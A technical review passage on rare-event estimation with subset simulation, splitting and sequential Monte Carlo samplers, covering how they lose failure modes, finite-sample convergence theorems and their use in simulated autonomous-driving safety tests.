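The sampler has also lost its advantage over plain Monte Carlo for finding B. Each run uses 21,000 simulations, but only the 1,000 original draws can land in B. Thirteen runs therefore use 273,000 simulations to get the same chance of finding B that plain Monte Carlo gets with 13,000. Replacing one of the ten moves at each stage with a fresh draw from the disturbance model helps a little, because a fresh draw can land in B regardless of the margin. The 2,000 extra chances reduce the share of runs that miss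 B from 79% to 50%.

### Breitung's counterexamples

A margin does not have to be flat to mislead the sampler. It is enough for it to fall at different rates in different directions. The best known of Breitung's counterexamples again has two standard normal disturbances, and its margin is the smaller of

m₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ for x₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − x₁ beyond;

m₂ = 2.3 − x₂ for x₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ beyond.

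The system fails if x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the x₁ mode. But m₁ falls slowly until just before failure, while m₂ falls fast at first and then levels off. If each level keeps a tenth of the probability, the x₁ mode's share of the distribution drops from 49% at the first level to 0.9% at the second, then recovers to 7%, about 50% and finally 99%. With 500 particles per level, the 50 survivors at the second level include on average less than one from the x₁ mode. A run that loses this mode gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

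Kanjilal and Bect also ran this problem 10,000 times, keeping 100 of 500 particles at each level. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, within about 1% of the plain Monte Carlo value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Yet most of the runs grossly underestimated the probability, and the root-mean-square error was 1.89 powers of ten, a factor of nearly 80. So the pattern in the gust example also appears in experiments, with much larger errors. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) used the same problem as a benchmark for an algorithm that fits simple approximations to the margin in separate parts of the space, and most of its runs also underestimated the failure probability at first.

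Another of Breitung's cases changes only the margin and keeps the failures fixed, as the gust example did. The system fails if x₁ exceeds 5 or x₂ falls below −4. With a straight-line margin for each component, subset simulation correctly gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. After reshaping the margin for x₂ into an S-shaped curve, Breitung reports 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of the x₁ failure alone. The formula he prints would not have this effect, because the reshaped margin is about 0.5 under ordinary conditions, against 5 for the other component, so particles are still steered towards the x₂ failure. Multiplying the reshaped margin by 100 produces the error in most runs, without changing which disturbances cause failure.

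These examples have two dimensions and Breitung designed them to defeat subset simulation, so they do not show how often real simulators behave this way. The air traffic study by Blom and colleagues, where levels based on distance missed the communication failures behind most of the risk, suggests that some do. Breitung's main complaint is that users cannot tell when subset simulation has gone wrong, and he recommends it only where an independent method can confirm the result. He prefers to search for the most probable failure points and approximate the failure boundary around them, but he acknowledges that this search must also start from several places to find all of those points.

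Testers can't rely on standard errors to detect a lost failure mode. Even on a problem that subset simulation handles well, Breitung found the estimates from 500 runs so skewed that an interval computed from their mean and standard deviation was meaningless. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normally distributed, so intervals on that scale made more sense. Neither kind of interval would help a tester in the gust example whose few runs had all missed B.

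### Why mixing within each mode can be enough

Despite these failures, sequential Monte Carlo has an advantage over a single Markov chain when there are several modes. A chain estimates the relative probability of two modes from the share of time it spends in each, so it has to move between them many times. These moves become very rare if the region between the modes has low probability.

A population does not need these trips. Let Aⱼ be a region that contains mode j. Its probability at one stage follows from its probability at the stage before:

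πₜ(Aⱼ) = πₜ₋₁(Aⱼ) × (average weight in Aⱼ) / (average weight overall).

To estimate the average weight in Aⱼ, the tester needs particles that represent the inside of Aⱼ, and moves that never leave Aⱼ can produce them. In the original gust example, 11.2% of the particles on B's side survive the level of 0.7, compared with 14.8% of all particles. B's share therefore falls from 25.4% to 25.4% × 0.112/0.148 = 19.2%, although no gust has crossed between sides. But later moves don't correct errors in the shares, so every mode needs enough particles at every stage.

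Several recent theorems use this idea to give guarantees for a finite number of particles. Below, n is the number of stages, J is the number of modes, and r is an upper bound on the density ratio πₜ(x)/πₜ₋₁(x). The most important quantity is s, the smallest share any mode has at any stage.

Mathews and Schmidler (2022), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions*, consider moves that never leave the current mode. Take any function f with values between −1 and 1, for example one that equals 1 in mode B and 0 elsewhere. With probability at least 3/4, the average of f over the final particles is within ε of its true value (times a factor that is at most 1.03), provided that

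N > (1/ε²) × max{ 3456 (nr/s)² ln(64nJ/s), J² ln(1024J²) }.

The moves must also bring the particles in each mode close to that mode's own distribution, to within s/(16Nn) in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The particles may start from any distribution whose density is at most seven times the mode's own, and the proof shows that resampling provides such a starting distribution. The result does not depend on the time to mix across the whole space. For some targets made of several well-behaved components, the computation needed therefore grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the corresponding single chain needs exponentially more as the problem grows.

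In practice, moves sometimes do cross between modes. Paulin, Jasra and Thiery (2018), in *Error Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Multimodal Distributions*, had already allowed this, but only for the variance in the limit of a very large population. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2024), in *Convergence Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo on Multimodal Distributions Using Soft Decomposition*, allow it for a finite one. They describe each stage as a mixture of overlapping components, with s now the smallest weight of any component. If b is the largest distance of f from its average, the mean squared error is below ε when

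N ≥ n × max{ 4rJ(1 + 3b²)/(sε), 128 r^(35/8) J^(7/4) / s^(15/8) }

and the moves at each stage run for a time of at least 2Cr⁷. C is a constant that is larger the more slowly the moves mix within the worst component. The seventh power strongly favours short steps between stages. If the density at most doubles from one stage to the next, the factor 2r⁷ is 256, but if it can grow tenfold, the factor is 20 million.

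A result by Han (2025), in *Convergence of a Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithm Towards Multimodal Distributions on R^d*, concerns densities proportional to exp(−U(x)/η). Here U is a smooth energy function with two wells, and η is a temperature that the algorithm lowers in stages. At low temperature nearly all the probability lies at the bottom of the wells. The moves are Langevin dynamics, which follow the slope of U downhill with added random noise. For any θ and δ between 0 and 1, the particle average of a bounded function is within δ times the function's range of the true average with probability at least 1 − θ, provided that

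n ≥ 1/η and N ≥ c (n²/δ²) ln(n/θ),

and the moves at each stage run for long enough, a time that also grows polynomially. The constant c does not depend on the temperature. For wells of equal depth the total cost grows as (1/η)⁷, whereas a single chain needs a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. With constants set aside and a barrier of height 1, the chain is actually cheaper until 1/η reaches about 22. At 1/η = 50, the comparison is 8 × 10¹¹ against 5 × 10²¹.

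### What the theorems require

The conditions differ in detail, but all three results need every mode to keep a reasonable share of the probability along the way.

| Result | Mode weights | Intermediate distributions | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathews and Schmidler | No minimum, but N grows roughly as 1/s² | Bounded density ratio; one fixed division of the space into modes | Mix fast within each mode and never leave it |
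| Lee and Santana-Gijzen | No minimum, but N grows as 1/s or up to about 1/s^1.9 | Bounded density ratio; every stage is a mixture of components | Mix fast within each component and may cross |
| Han | Both wells keep a fixed minimum share at all temperatures | One smooth energy function, cooled in stages | Langevin dynamics, which need the gradient of U |

A tester can check some of these conditions. In splitting, the density ratio is one divided by the surviving fraction, which is measured in every run. The tester can start several chains inside a mode and compare them to see whether moves mix well there. Han's setting is further from failure testing, because his theorem requires a smooth energy and a failure distribution has a hard edge. He also does not work out how the constants depend on the dimension.

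The mode weights are the main obstacle, because calculating s requires a complete list of modes and the missing one may be what makes s small. In a run on the flat margin that has lost B, the tester sees one mode with a share of 100% at every stage and concludes that s = 1, the best possible value. The true value is about 0.0035, which is B's share at the first level. The conditions therefore look most favourable in the runs that have failed. Estimating what a set of samples has not yet revealed is a separate statistical problem.

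Even when s is known, the formula of Mathews and Schmidler is no guide to how many particles to use. The original gust example has n = 3, J = 2, r = 11.2 and s = 0.147. For an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the formula gives 140 billion particles, although 1,000 work well. With the flat margin, it gives nearly 5,000 times as many. The comparison is more useful than either count, because the problem with the flat margin is indeed far harder.

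The smallest share may also be too pessimistic a measure. Lee and Santana-Gijzen conjecture that a small mode requires more computation only if its weight grows again later. The bound by Paulin and colleagues already depends on the largest factor by which any mode's share grows from one stage to the next. The examples above fit the conjecture. In the original gust problem, B's share shrinks from 25% to 15%, and the method works. With the flat margin, B's share grows about 40-fold after the first level, and in Breitung's problem the main mode's share grows more than 100-fold after the second.

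The intermediate distributions therefore matter as much as the number of particles. They are often built by raising the final density to powers between 0 and 1. Suppose the final distribution has two equally probable normal components in 96 dimensions, one half as wide as the other. At a power of one half, the narrow component has about 2⁻⁴⁸ of the total probability, or one part in 3 × 10¹⁴, so no realistic population would include a particle from it. For targets like this, Lee and Santana-Gijzen cite a proof that any method that can only evaluate the density and its slope at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations in general.

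Special structure can make particular cases tractable. Paulin and colleagues studied the Potts model, a model of magnetism whose distribution has both wide and narrow peaks at its critical temperature. Standard tempering takes exponential time in this case, but they designed a different sequence of intermediate distributions for which computing time grows only as the cube of the system's size.

### Separate thresholds for separate directions

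Kanjilal and Bect's directional subset simulation prevents particles in one failure mode from displacing those in another. The tester divides the disturbance space into bins, each covering a range of directions from the origin. Each bin has its own threshold, which keeps a fixed fraction of the particles in that bin. Particles therefore survive in directions where the margin falls slowly, even if it falls much faster elsewhere. The total failure probability is the sum of the bins' failure probabilities. The algorithm stops when an upper estimate of the failure probability in the unfinished bins is below a thousandth of the total found so far.

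The test used Breitung's problem with two bins of equal probability and ran each version 10,000 times. The true failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Particles per level | Average estimate | Error in powers of ten | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.89 | 4,527 |
| Bins that separate the modes | 500 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 4,816 |
| Badly chosen bins | 500 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.88 | 5,093 |
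| Standard | 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 | 29,347 |
| Bins that separate the modes | 4,000 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 37,845 |
| Badly chosen bins | 4,000 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 39,787 |

With good bins and 500 particles, the typical error falls from a factor of nearly 80 to about 3, with 6% more simulations. The badly chosen bins separate positive from negative x₁. This puts the main mode in the same bin as half of the other mode, so the two still compete and the benefit disappears.

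On the problem with four identical modes, using a separate bin for each quadrant kept samples in all four modes in a typical run, while the standard method lost some. With 500 particles, the error in the probability estimate was slightly larger, at 0.44 powers of ten compared with 0.40, because the same particles now had to set four thresholds. Kanjilal and Bect consider this loss of accuracy reasonable when the tester needs to know all the modes.

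The bins are hard to choose. Kanjilal and Bect suggest relying on experts who already have an idea of how the system fails, but this helps less with failures that nobody expects. The obvious default of one bin per combination of signs gives far too many bins for the driving problem, which has 96 disturbance variables. Kanjilal and Bect also propose creating bins automatically by clustering the particles during the run, but they have not built this yet.

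Bins would not help with the flat margin. Almost every particle in the bin for leftward gusts has the same margin, 3, so the sampler cannot rank them. The stopping rule could make matters worse because it assumes that each new threshold removes most of the bin's probability, whereas a threshold of 3 removes none. Unless the program detects the tie, its upper estimate for the left bin shrinks at every stage until the program stops, and B appears to be ruled out.

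### Several proposals at once

Subset adaptive importance sampling keeps the falling thresholds but replaces the Markov chain moves with draws from several normal distributions, called proposals. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) select the most dangerous samples from each proposal separately, so that no single proposal dominates the choice of the next threshold. The algorithm then assigns every sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refits each proposal's centre and spread. Likelihood ratios correct the final estimate, as in ordinary importance sampling.

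One test has four separate failure regions in two dimensions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With four proposals, the method found all four regions, while cross-entropy population Monte Carlo, which also adapts several proposals, found two. With 50 draws from each proposal per stage, the method's relative error was 16%, compared with 527% for cross-entropy population Monte Carlo. At 200 draws from each proposal, the method's error was 4.5% with four proposals but 34% with two, so this method, too, requires a rough estimate of the number of modes.

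Helal and Elvira did not compare their method with standard subset simulation. Their other comparison is with a variant that uses one proposal and draws fewer samples per stage at the same setting. When both methods draw 200 samples per stage, the errors on the four-region problem are 16% and 21%, a much smaller gap than in the comparison with the other method. On an easier problem with three failure regions (failure probability 0.0035), the same comparison gives errors of 16% and 73%.

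On a problem with many scattered failure regions and a failure probability of 7%, cross-entropy population Monte Carlo had about half the new method's error when both used 30 proposals and 50 draws from each. The high-dimensional test went up to 100 variables, and at 80 the estimate was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ against a true value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but that problem has only one failure region. None of the four tests combines many dimensions with several modes, which is the case that matters for a driving simulator.

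Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, drop the sequence of intermediate distributions. In samplers that work in stages, early stages can lead the whole population away from an important region, which they compare to an optimiser getting stuck in a local minimum. Their method first collects failures using niching, a technique from evolutionary algorithms that keeps groups of candidates around several optima at once. It then fits a mixture of distributions to those failures for importance sampling. The Markov chains that collect the failures may visit the modes in the wrong proportions, so the method also corrects the mixture weights. They report that it consistently avoided the breakdowns of existing samplers on several problems with multiple modes.

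The margin cannot guide any method where it does not change, but the tester can make the dangerous inputs more common. If the first 1,000 gusts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 instead of 1, about 40 of them land in mode B, and likelihood ratios correct for the change. This works well for one variable, but doubling the spread of all 96 variables in the driving problem would make the ratios so uneven that a few samples would carry nearly all the weight. The tester therefore has to choose which inputs to exaggerate, as Blom and colleagues did with equipment failures, which again requires suspecting the right cause in advance.

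## What has splitting found in simulated driving tests?

The examples so far had known failure modes, so anyone could check which ones a sampler had missed. Nobody has a list of the failure modes of real driving software. In 2019, Norden and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to one such system, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises.

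### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Each run simulated 10 seconds of highway driving with six vehicles in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The safety margin came from the run's lowest time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A run counted as a failure if time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, with or without a crash. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that means a gap of less than 1 metre.

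Norden and colleagues started splitting with 450 particles and repeated the procedure seven times. For comparison, they ran about 160,000 plain simulations. The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, which they converted to one failure in 1,250 miles. Ten thousand runs of 10 seconds make 28 hours of driving, so the conversion implies an average speed of 45 miles per hour. It also assumes that real highway driving resembles a continuous series of these 10-second scenes. At this rate, the plain simulations would contain only about 16 failures, so even the reference estimate they provide has a relative error of about 25%.

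For the rarest events, splitting's estimates had up to 10 times less variance than plain Monte Carlo's, so plain Monte Carlo would have needed up to 10 times as many simulations for the same accuracy. Splitting did worse for common events. This fits the gust example, where a failure probability of one in 630 was barely low enough for splitting to make up for the extra simulations its Markov chain moves required. The factor of 10 is rough because it comes from only seven runs, too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the estimates were normally distributed, a measured factor of 10 would be compatible with a true factor between 2 and 24.

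Norden and colleagues also report a larger variance reduction, about 100 times, from combining splitting with a second sampler. They trained the second sampler on the output of splitting and drew new disturbances from it. Any failure mode that splitting missed would therefore have been absent from the training data. In an earlier study, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used adaptive importance sampling without splitting to evaluate a driving system in a highway scenario 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

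The OpenPilot failures fell into four clusters, one for each combination of weather (sun or rain) and relative speed between the vehicles (low or high). Norden and colleagues traced a fault to the interface between perception, which works out where lanes and vehicles are, and planning, which decides what the car should do. A faulty interface could cause failures in both sun and rain, so the four clusters don't necessarily reflect four separate defects.

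The experiment also can't show how many kinds of failure are missing from the list. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the mixing of the Markov chains limit the modes they can find. Suppose one ordinary run in 500 starts on the path to some failure mode. A population of 450 would contain no such run 41% of the time, but all seven populations together would contain none only 0.2% of the time. Slow mixing is harder to fix with repetition, and in 2026 Kanjilal and Bect still gave trapped chains as the reason for their new method.

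The failure rate is a poor description of OpenPilot on the road because the test left out radar and driver monitoring. Radar would have given the software a second measurement of the distance to other vehicles, and the system relies on an attentive driver. OpenPilot has also changed since 2019, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

### Traffic rules as the safety margin

Time-to-collision covers only one sort of danger. A car can also break the law by braking for no reason or holding up traffic, and these failures need a different margin. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that other researchers had already written in temporal logic. The rules require a car to keep a safe distance, avoid unnecessary braking, avoid obstructing traffic, and drive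 no faster than the traffic on its left. The last three have exceptions or depend on what nearby vehicles are doing, so no single distance could express them.

Their method branches each simulation at the step where the trajectory first crossed the current level. To find that step, a program called a monitor updates the robustness of the rule at every time step. All four rules have the form "at every moment, the following must hold", and whether that condition holds depends only on the present and the past. The robustness so far is therefore the lowest value yet seen, which can fall but never rise. The monitor stores these values so that the method can look up the first step below the level without evaluating the whole rule again for every prefix of every trajectory.

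The scenario is a 4-second lane change. The car under test starts at 20 metres per second and has a target speed of 30, but a stationary obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead. A slower vehicle moves into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another merges from the right after 1 second. Starting positions and traffic behaviour are the same in every run, and all the randomness comes from perception errors. Since the simulator could not produce realistic laser-scanner data, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a statistical model on 65,500 entries from a public driving dataset. For each obstacle, the model samples whether the detector misses it and, if not, how far off the detected position and angle are.

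Splitting used 250 trajectories and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. Plain Monte Carlo used 250 simulations, and a further 100,000 simulations provided the reference estimate. The third method, importance sampling, used a neural network trained over ten stages of 250 simulations each to produce more dangerous perception errors. The table gives the average estimates and, for splitting, the reported spread.

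| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 ± 0.0062 | 0.012 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 ± 0.0021 | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Traffic flow | 0.0036 | 0.0047 ± 0.0034 | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Faster than left lane | 0.000048 | 0.00035 ± 0.0018 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the first three rules but about seven times too high for the rarest one. The reference value for that rule is uncertain, because it rests on about five violations in 100,000 simulations, but that uncertainty could explain only a factor of two or three. The standard deviation printed for that rule is also too large for the five repetitions mentioned in the table's heading, since five non-negative numbers with an average of 0.00035 have a standard deviation of at most 0.0008.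 The other printed standard deviations therefore deserve some caution as well.

Importance sampling did far worse. A fourth method, with a fixed proposal that made the detector miss half of all obstacles, gave estimates near 10⁻⁸ for three of the rules and zero for the rarest. This is because a few unusual runs determine the estimate. Three obstacles over 40 time steps give 120 chances to miss, so if the real detector missed 5% of the time, a typical run with 60 misses would have a likelihood ratio of about 10⁻⁴³. The version with a learned proposal found more violations of the traffic-flow rule as training went on, but its probability estimate kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that it had learned to produce a small set of unlikely failures.

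Innes and Ramamoorthy report that splitting also beat plain Monte Carlo, but splitting had a much larger budget. If each stage keeps 90% of the trajectories, reaching the safe-distance rule's probability of 0.0091 takes about 45 stages, and replacing 25 trajectories per stage adds about 1,100 partial simulations to the first 250. With 1,365 simulations, plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of 28% on this rule, while the reported spread for splitting is 68% of the reference value. The same calculation gives 54% for plain Monte Carlo against 105% for splitting on unnecessary braking, and 42% against 94% on traffic flow. Partial simulations take less computation than whole ones, but plain Monte Carlo would still have a smaller relative error on all three rules even if they took half as much. Plain Monte Carlo was also unlucky on the traffic-flow rule, since all five batches of 250 simulations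 would find no violations only about 1% of the time.

So only violations of the fourth rule were rare enough to need splitting, and there the method was fragile. When it discarded too many or too few trajectories per stage, it often ran into the flat margin problem again: all trajectories at some stage had the same robustness, and the run could not continue. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates the comparison, and they plan to repeat it with a fixed amount of computation.

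The study measured only the probability of breaking each rule. The four rules define four kinds of failure, which the engineers chose in advance. The study does not examine whether the same rule was broken in several different ways, or whether the sampler found all of those ways.

### Two cars and one gap

The second driving study from 2024 uses much simpler physics and estimates much smaller probabilities. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, by Zaker, Blom and colleagues, simulates two automated cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road. Both decide at the same moment to move into the same gap in the middle lane. The right-hand car has "situation awareness", meaning it gets the other car's position, speed and intention once the two are close enough. After a random reaction delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns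 to its own lane if that time is 10 seconds or less. With the chosen parameters, the cars always collide if neither is aware of the other.

The levels are defined by six nested ellipses around each car. A simulation reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of that size touch. The smallest ellipse passes through the car's corners, and the largest is twice its size. Contact between the smallest ellipses counts as a collision. Cars travelling side by side are still about 67 centimetres apart when these ellipses touch, so this definition, too, counts some near misses as collisions.

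If the program drew the car's reaction delay at the start of a run, branching the run later could not change that delay. Zaker and colleagues therefore give the car a probability of reacting at each instant, which depends on how long it has been aware of the danger. This leaves the overall distribution of delays unchanged, but lets each copy draw its remaining delay afresh. Testers could treat other randomly timed events the same way, such as a sensor failure.

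They varied the distance at which awareness begins. The table converts that distance to metres between the centres of two cars side by side.

| Awareness begins at | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 3.60 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.71 m | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.81 m | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 3.87 m | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 3.96 m | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Noticing the other car about 35 centimetres earlier reduces the collision probability 350-fold. Plain Monte Carlo confirms the first two estimates to within 10%, but it cannot confirm the other three because it produced no collisions in those cases.

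It is unclear how many simulations each method used. The study reports 100 trials of 100 particles for splitting and describes the Monte Carlo simulation as corresponding to it, which suggests 10,000 simulations. But 10,000 plain simulations can only give multiples of 0.0001, so they cannot produce an estimate of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, whereas one million could. If plain Monte Carlo also used a million simulations at 3.81 metres, splitting's estimate implies that seven or eight should have ended in collision, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either plain Monte Carlo used fewer simulations there or splitting's estimate is too high. The study reports no standard deviations that would help decide between these explanations.

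The goal was again only to estimate the probability. The scenario allows only one type of collision, between two named cars in one gap, so the study offers no evidence on whether splitting keeps several failure modes.

### From collisions to injuries

The test by Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) is closer to industrial practice and has the strongest reference of the four. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* examines a cruise control with emergency braking when another vehicle cuts in ahead. Earlier subset simulation tests of lane changes and cut-ins estimated only the probability of collision. This one estimates the probability of a serious or worse injury and that of a critical or worse injury from the same run.

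The disturbance model comes from 12,443 recorded cut-ins, and its 15 variables describe the other vehicle's path and the starting conditions. The sensors have a forward range of only 30 metres, to imitate a perception fault. Without this limit, failures were so rare that a reference estimate from plain Monte Carlo would have needed billions of simulations.

A margin that stopped at the collision could not separate a light bump from a severe crash. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore used

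m = 27.2 − min(b, 1) − v,

where b is the share of the available braking power that the car needs to avoid a collision, and v is the speed difference at impact in metres per second (zero if there is no collision). Before a crash, the margin falls as the necessary braking increases. Afterwards it falls with the force of the impact, until it reaches zero at 26.2 metres per second, where the chance of a critical injury is 40%.

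The first part of this margin was flat for most of the population, since only about 6% of ordinary cut-ins gave a meaningful value of b. Gyllenhammar and colleagues doubled the first population to 20,000 and kept only 5% of it. This provides enough starting points for the dangers that b measures, but it does not help find failures that start from the other 94% of cut-ins. They considered adding another term to the margin to guide those simulations, but warned that several terms may pull the sampler in conflicting directions.

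They repeated the run 36 times, with about 96,000 simulations each, and compared the results with 193 million plain simulations.

| Injury | Subset simulation, average of 36 runs | Standard deviation | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimates are three to four times too high, although the runs agree with each other to within about 12%. Chance cannot explain an error this large, and more runs would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The method therefore does not reach the same accuracy with the claimed reduction to more than 1,000 times fewer simulations. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but the method may not err in the same direction on another system.

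Gyllenhammar and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two estimates for critical injury comes from the ends of the curve that converts impact speed into injury risk. Subset simulation reached very fast collisions that the plain simulations never contained. But these collisions are too rare to explain the gap. According to the sampler's own levels, impacts above about 26.7 metres per second have a probability of around 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the two estimates differ by 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Part of the error could lie in the weights. The printed formula assumes that every level keeps 10% of the samples, but the first kept 5%. A program that used the formula without adjustment would give all later levels twice the correct weight.

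The study provides slightly more evidence on diversity than the two from 2024. In one run, the paths of the other vehicle at the seventh level formed three distinct groups of high-speed cut-ins. In some of them, the other vehicle started in the car's own lane, so it did not actually cut in. The fitted disturbance model allowed such starts, and the sampler moved particles there because they led to severe crashes. The engineers therefore learned about their traffic model as well as the cruise control.

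They also compared collisions from subset simulation with those from plain Monte Carlo on two variables. By the sixth level, where all impacts exceeded 15 metres per second, the two distributions matched closely. This is a useful check that the particles had not all gathered in one unusual region, but a comparison on two of the 15 variables could still miss the loss of a mode. They did not count the groups in the other 35 runs or look for them among the plain simulations, so we cannot tell from this study how often subset simulation loses one.

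### What engineers in industry make of such tests

Interest in these methods has grown because running the real driving software inside a simulator is slow. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that millions of samples take a long time even on a computing cluster. It recommends rare-event methods such as importance sampling or splitting in this situation, but does not test them.

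In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners from a car manufacturer assessed 17 studies on testing end-to-end driving systems, in which one learned model covers most of the path from sensors to driving decisions. One of the studies, by Ji and colleagues (2025), combines subset simulation with adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo and uses recorded car-following traffic to generate rare failures. The practitioners considered most of the approaches promising but questioned whether the generated scenarios were realistic, and pointed out that even a simple traffic situation has many variables. They also doubted that their current simulation infrastructure could support such testing on a large scale.

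Before the assessment, a smaller group rated 12 open questions for importance and urgency. One of the two top-rated questions was how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Sixteen of the 17 studies generate critical scenarios, and Song and colleagues found only one that addresses completeness.

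## What do gradients, learned maps and repair add?

The driving tests used the safety margin only to rank simulations. Some simulators can also compute the margin's gradient, which shows how small changes in each disturbance variable would move the system closer to failure or further from it. Neural bridge sampling adds gradients and a learned map to sequential Monte Carlo to estimate failure probabilities more accurately. RADIUM uses gradients to find failures and repair the system in the same run.

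### Where the gradient comes from

In a differentiable simulator, software applies the chain rule backwards through every time step, so one extra pass gives the slopes for all disturbance variables. Nudging each variable in turn would take 1,281 simulations for 1,280 variables. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) found that their simulators took between 1.1 and 4.7 times as long to run with gradients as without.

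Few simulators provide gradients, so Dawson and colleagues could not use CARLA, the simulator from the OpenPilot test, and had to write their own simulator and image renderer. When gradients are unavailable, a tester can fit an approximate model to the margins already computed and use that model's gradients instead.

A gradient only gives information about the area close to a particle. In the gust example, it points right from a gust of 1 and left from a gust of −1, so it helps a particle reach the nearer mode faster but doesn't help it find the other. With the flat margin, the slope is zero for all gusts between −3.5 and 0, so gradients don't help find mode B.

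### The path and the moves in neural bridge sampling

O'Kelly and Sinha, who had worked on the OpenPilot test, developed the method with others. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a form of tempering whose intermediate distributions are

πₖ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−βₖ max(m(x), 0)).

All failures keep their full weight, while safe disturbances lose more weight the further they are from failure. The program raises β from 0 in steps, each as large as possible while the average weight of the particles stays at or above 0.3. At every stage, it resamples the particles and then moves them. The run ends when a set fraction of the particles fail.

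The moves are a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a particle as a ball that receives a random push and then rolls across a landscape whose valleys are the probable disturbances. For normally distributed disturbances, this extends the move from the gust example, x′ = 0.9x + 0.436z. That move ignores the margin, and its proposals from a gust of 2.4 centre on 2.16, so particles tend to drift back towards ordinary conditions. The new method first shifts the random push z in the direction that lowers the margin, by an amount proportional to β. At β = 2.4, the proposals from 2.4 centre on 2.40, so the particle can explore its surroundings without this drift.

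Sinha and colleagues show the problem with pushing every particle downhill, using a system that fails when |x₁| and x₂ both exceed 3. Plain gradient descent squeezes all the samples onto two lines, and correcting the probabilities for this squeezing would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for most simulators. Hamiltonian moves preserve volume, so they need no such correction. The usual accept-or-reject test then keeps the particles distributed according to the target.

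### The learned map and the bridge estimate

After each stage, the program trains a normalizing flow on the particles. This invertible neural network maps them to an approximately standard normal distribution. The program then makes its next moves in the mapped space, where a thin, curved failure region becomes a round cloud that is easy to explore.

A map can also bring separate failure modes together. An ideal map for the gust example would send mode B to values below −1.05 and mode A to values above it. The 6.5 units of safe gusts between them would shrink to a single point, so an ordinary move could cross from one mode to the other. A real flow is smooth, so it achieves this only roughly. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how often particles crossed. Crossings would let the population correct the shares of modes it already contains, but would not help it find a mode that has no particles,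 because the network learns only from existing particles.

The failure probability is again a product of ratios between neighbouring stages. Splitting and ordinary tempering estimate each ratio from the earlier population alone. Bridge sampling uses both populations. If wₖ(x) is the weight that takes a particle from stage k − 1 to stage k, the estimate is

Rₖ = (average of √wₖ over stage k − 1) / (average of 1/√wₖ over stage k),

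P̂ = R₁ × R₂ × … × R_K × (fraction of the final particles that fail).

The square roots make the weights less uneven. For a step from β = 0 to 2, a gust of 2 has 55 times the weight of no gust, but only 7.4 times after taking square roots. Mapping each population to nearly the same normal distribution makes neighbouring stages overlap more, which reduces the error further. Unlike splitting with fixed levels, the method is not exactly unbiased, because its estimate is a ratio of averages.

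A run with 1,000 particles and K stages takes 1,000 + 10,000K simulations, because each stage uses eight simulations per particle for moves and two more for the mapped estimate. The six test problems needed 7 to 11 stages, or 71,000 to 111,000 simulations per run.

### Results on six test problems

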